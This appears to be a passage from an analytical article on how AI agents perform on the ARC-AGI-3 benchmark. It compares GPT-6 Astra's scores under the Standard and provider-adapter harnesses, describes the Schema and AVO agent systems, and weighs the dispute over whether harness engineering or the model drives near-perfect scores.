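Some of these failures look like the result of lost reasoning. In the game ar25, Opus 4.7 discovered at step 227 of the second level that it could move the axis of a mirror, but later invented rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect in the same game but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was, guessing Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. A model that has to reinterpret the game at every turn could easily behave like this.

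Other failures don't fit that explanation. The failure in ka59 came from a wrong belief that lasted too long, like the false notes in the Pokémon runs, and better memory might have preserved it more reliably. The confusion with Breakout came from training. OpenAI's analysis also concerns its own models, so Opus 4.7 may not have lost its reasoning in the same way. ARC Prize had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode that made it explain itself, because the ordinary runs did not return its reasoning.

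### How GPT-6 Astra plays

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the clearest comparison of the two harnesses, with semi-private scores and total costs at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard, % | Provider Adapter, % | Standard cost, thousands of $ | Adapter cost, thousands of $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
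| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |

With the Standard harness, the score was 24 points lower at medium effort than at maximum effort. With the adapter, the scores at different effort levels were within a point or so of each other, and gaps that small mean little because ARC Prize runs each test only once. One possible explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again at each turn, which takes effort, while a model that keeps its reasoning can reuse its conclusions.

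Higher reasoning effort also made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer calls.

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the adapter runs, because an agent gets full marks on any level where it beats the median, and beating it on 96% of levels would give a score far above 62.7%.

ARC Prize attributes much of this efficiency to the way the model represented the games. Astra turned each one into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of the state and planning moves. Suppose, for example, that a container has four sides, numbered 0 to 3, that key A turns it by one side and that key B paints the side facing down. An agent could write this as

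A: *d* → *d* + 1 (mod 4)

B: paint side *d*

If side 0 faces down and the target has paint on sides 0 and 2, the agent can work out before pressing anything that B, A, A, B will win. Because reasoning uses no actions, the agent wastes none on the mistakes it catches this way. Opus 4.7 had discovered two rules much like these in cd82 but didn't combine them.

A model could also save such rules in its notes under the Standard harness, but Astra's lower score there suggests that the notes it kept were a poor substitute for its full reasoning. The agents in the hidden-digit test had a similar problem when they relied on their own notes.

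### Schema and AVO

Other developers went further than restoring the model's reasoning. The results below are for the public games only.

*Schema* is a harness built around an executable model of the game, a program that predicts the next frame from the current one and an action. The agent can check the program against every move it has recorded, and has to revise it when a prediction is wrong. Once the program matches the recorded moves, the agent can use it to search for a winning sequence without taking actions in the real game.

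When a prediction fails, an agent may need to change either its rules or its description of the state. The Schema announcement, quoted by the Hacker News commenter westurner, illustrates this with a nineteenth-century experiment that failed to detect the ether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel. Lorentz kept the ether and adjusted the rules, while Einstein removed it from the description of the world. Similarly, an agent that finds a door sometimes open and sometimes closed can add exceptions to its rule about doors or add a hidden switch to its description of the state. Claude Opus 4.5 needed to change its description of the state to account for the switches in the Pokémon Mansion.

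According to the announcement, Schema scores 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same public games, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction.

*AVO*, or Agentic Variation Operators, is an agent system that NVIDIA (2026) first used to write faster code for graphics processors. It adds a persistent memory and a supervisor that watches the whole run and can step in when progress stalls. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the agent and replaced only the tools and the evaluation. With Claude Opus 5, AVO finished all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA gives the model's own baseline as 30%, but the comparison is only approximate if that figure comes from the semi-private games.

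The two systems address different weaknesses. An executable model helps an agent that remembers its moves but draws the wrong conclusions from them, because the program exposes the contradiction. Managed memory and a supervisor help an agent that loses track of its conclusions or keeps following a failing plan. Both systems got nearly perfect scores, so we can't tell from the public games which works better.

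A simpler design may be enough. Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building agents, keeps the history in an external log, and the agent retrieves only what it needs. Strands Agents cites research in which this method scored about as well as Schema and another specialised harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens.

Scores near 100% on the public set also need some caution, because a harness's designers can play those games themselves. To illustrate the problem, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on the set by replaying human moves.

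### The model or the engineering

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9% (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). Constantin (2026) disputed this in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

ARC Prize had argued from the start that official scores should not depend on special harnesses, because it wanted to measure the models' general intelligence rather than the ingenuity of the people who prepared them for these games. Its technical paper supports this position with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by a team at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that the benefits of such engineering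 don't carry over to new games.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the game with the 97.1% score was not one of the three that the researchers had worked on, so the harness did carry over to at least one new game. The Duke harness also let the model search its own history with code, which is a fairly general idea. Faisal reports that by December this approach had won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize's annual competition.

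Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%. Its entry for an earlier prize, as ARC Prize describes it, used a small open model that wrote and ran Python code as it played. The winning score shows that systems built for these games can handle ones their designers have never seen, despite the suspicion that they only memorise the public games. It doesn't show that they would do well at a different kind of task, which was ARC Prize's other concern.

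OpenAI argues that its two settings are not specific to these games. It trains and deploys its models to work with their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions that most users never encounter. The people who set the baseline also remembered what they had just been thinking. On this view, the official harness was not neutral, because discarding the reasoning is as much an engineering decision as keeping it.

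ARC Prize replied that a standardised setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder. This concern is reasonable because each company designs its own adapter, and outsiders can't read the preserved reasoning to check exactly what passes from one turn to the next. If two models score differently with different adapters, the cause could be the model or the adapter.

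But the case for retained reasoning is much stronger than the case for a harness full of advice about puzzle games, because this gives the model only what it has already worked out. Retained reasoning also fits the technical paper's prediction that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up in the companies' own products, as happened when step-by-step prompting led to reasoning models.

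Constantin's headline is therefore only half right. At the same effort setting, the adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score by between 36 and 60 points. But official scores without an adapter also rose, from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, probably mostly because of the new model. Some of the increase may have come from the harness, if the September version kept notes that the July version would have dropped.

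ARC Prize now publishes both scores and treats them as measuring different things. The choice of harness affects which model looks best. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score with its adapter. Someone choosing an agent would care more about the adapter score, because it is closer to how the model will actually run.
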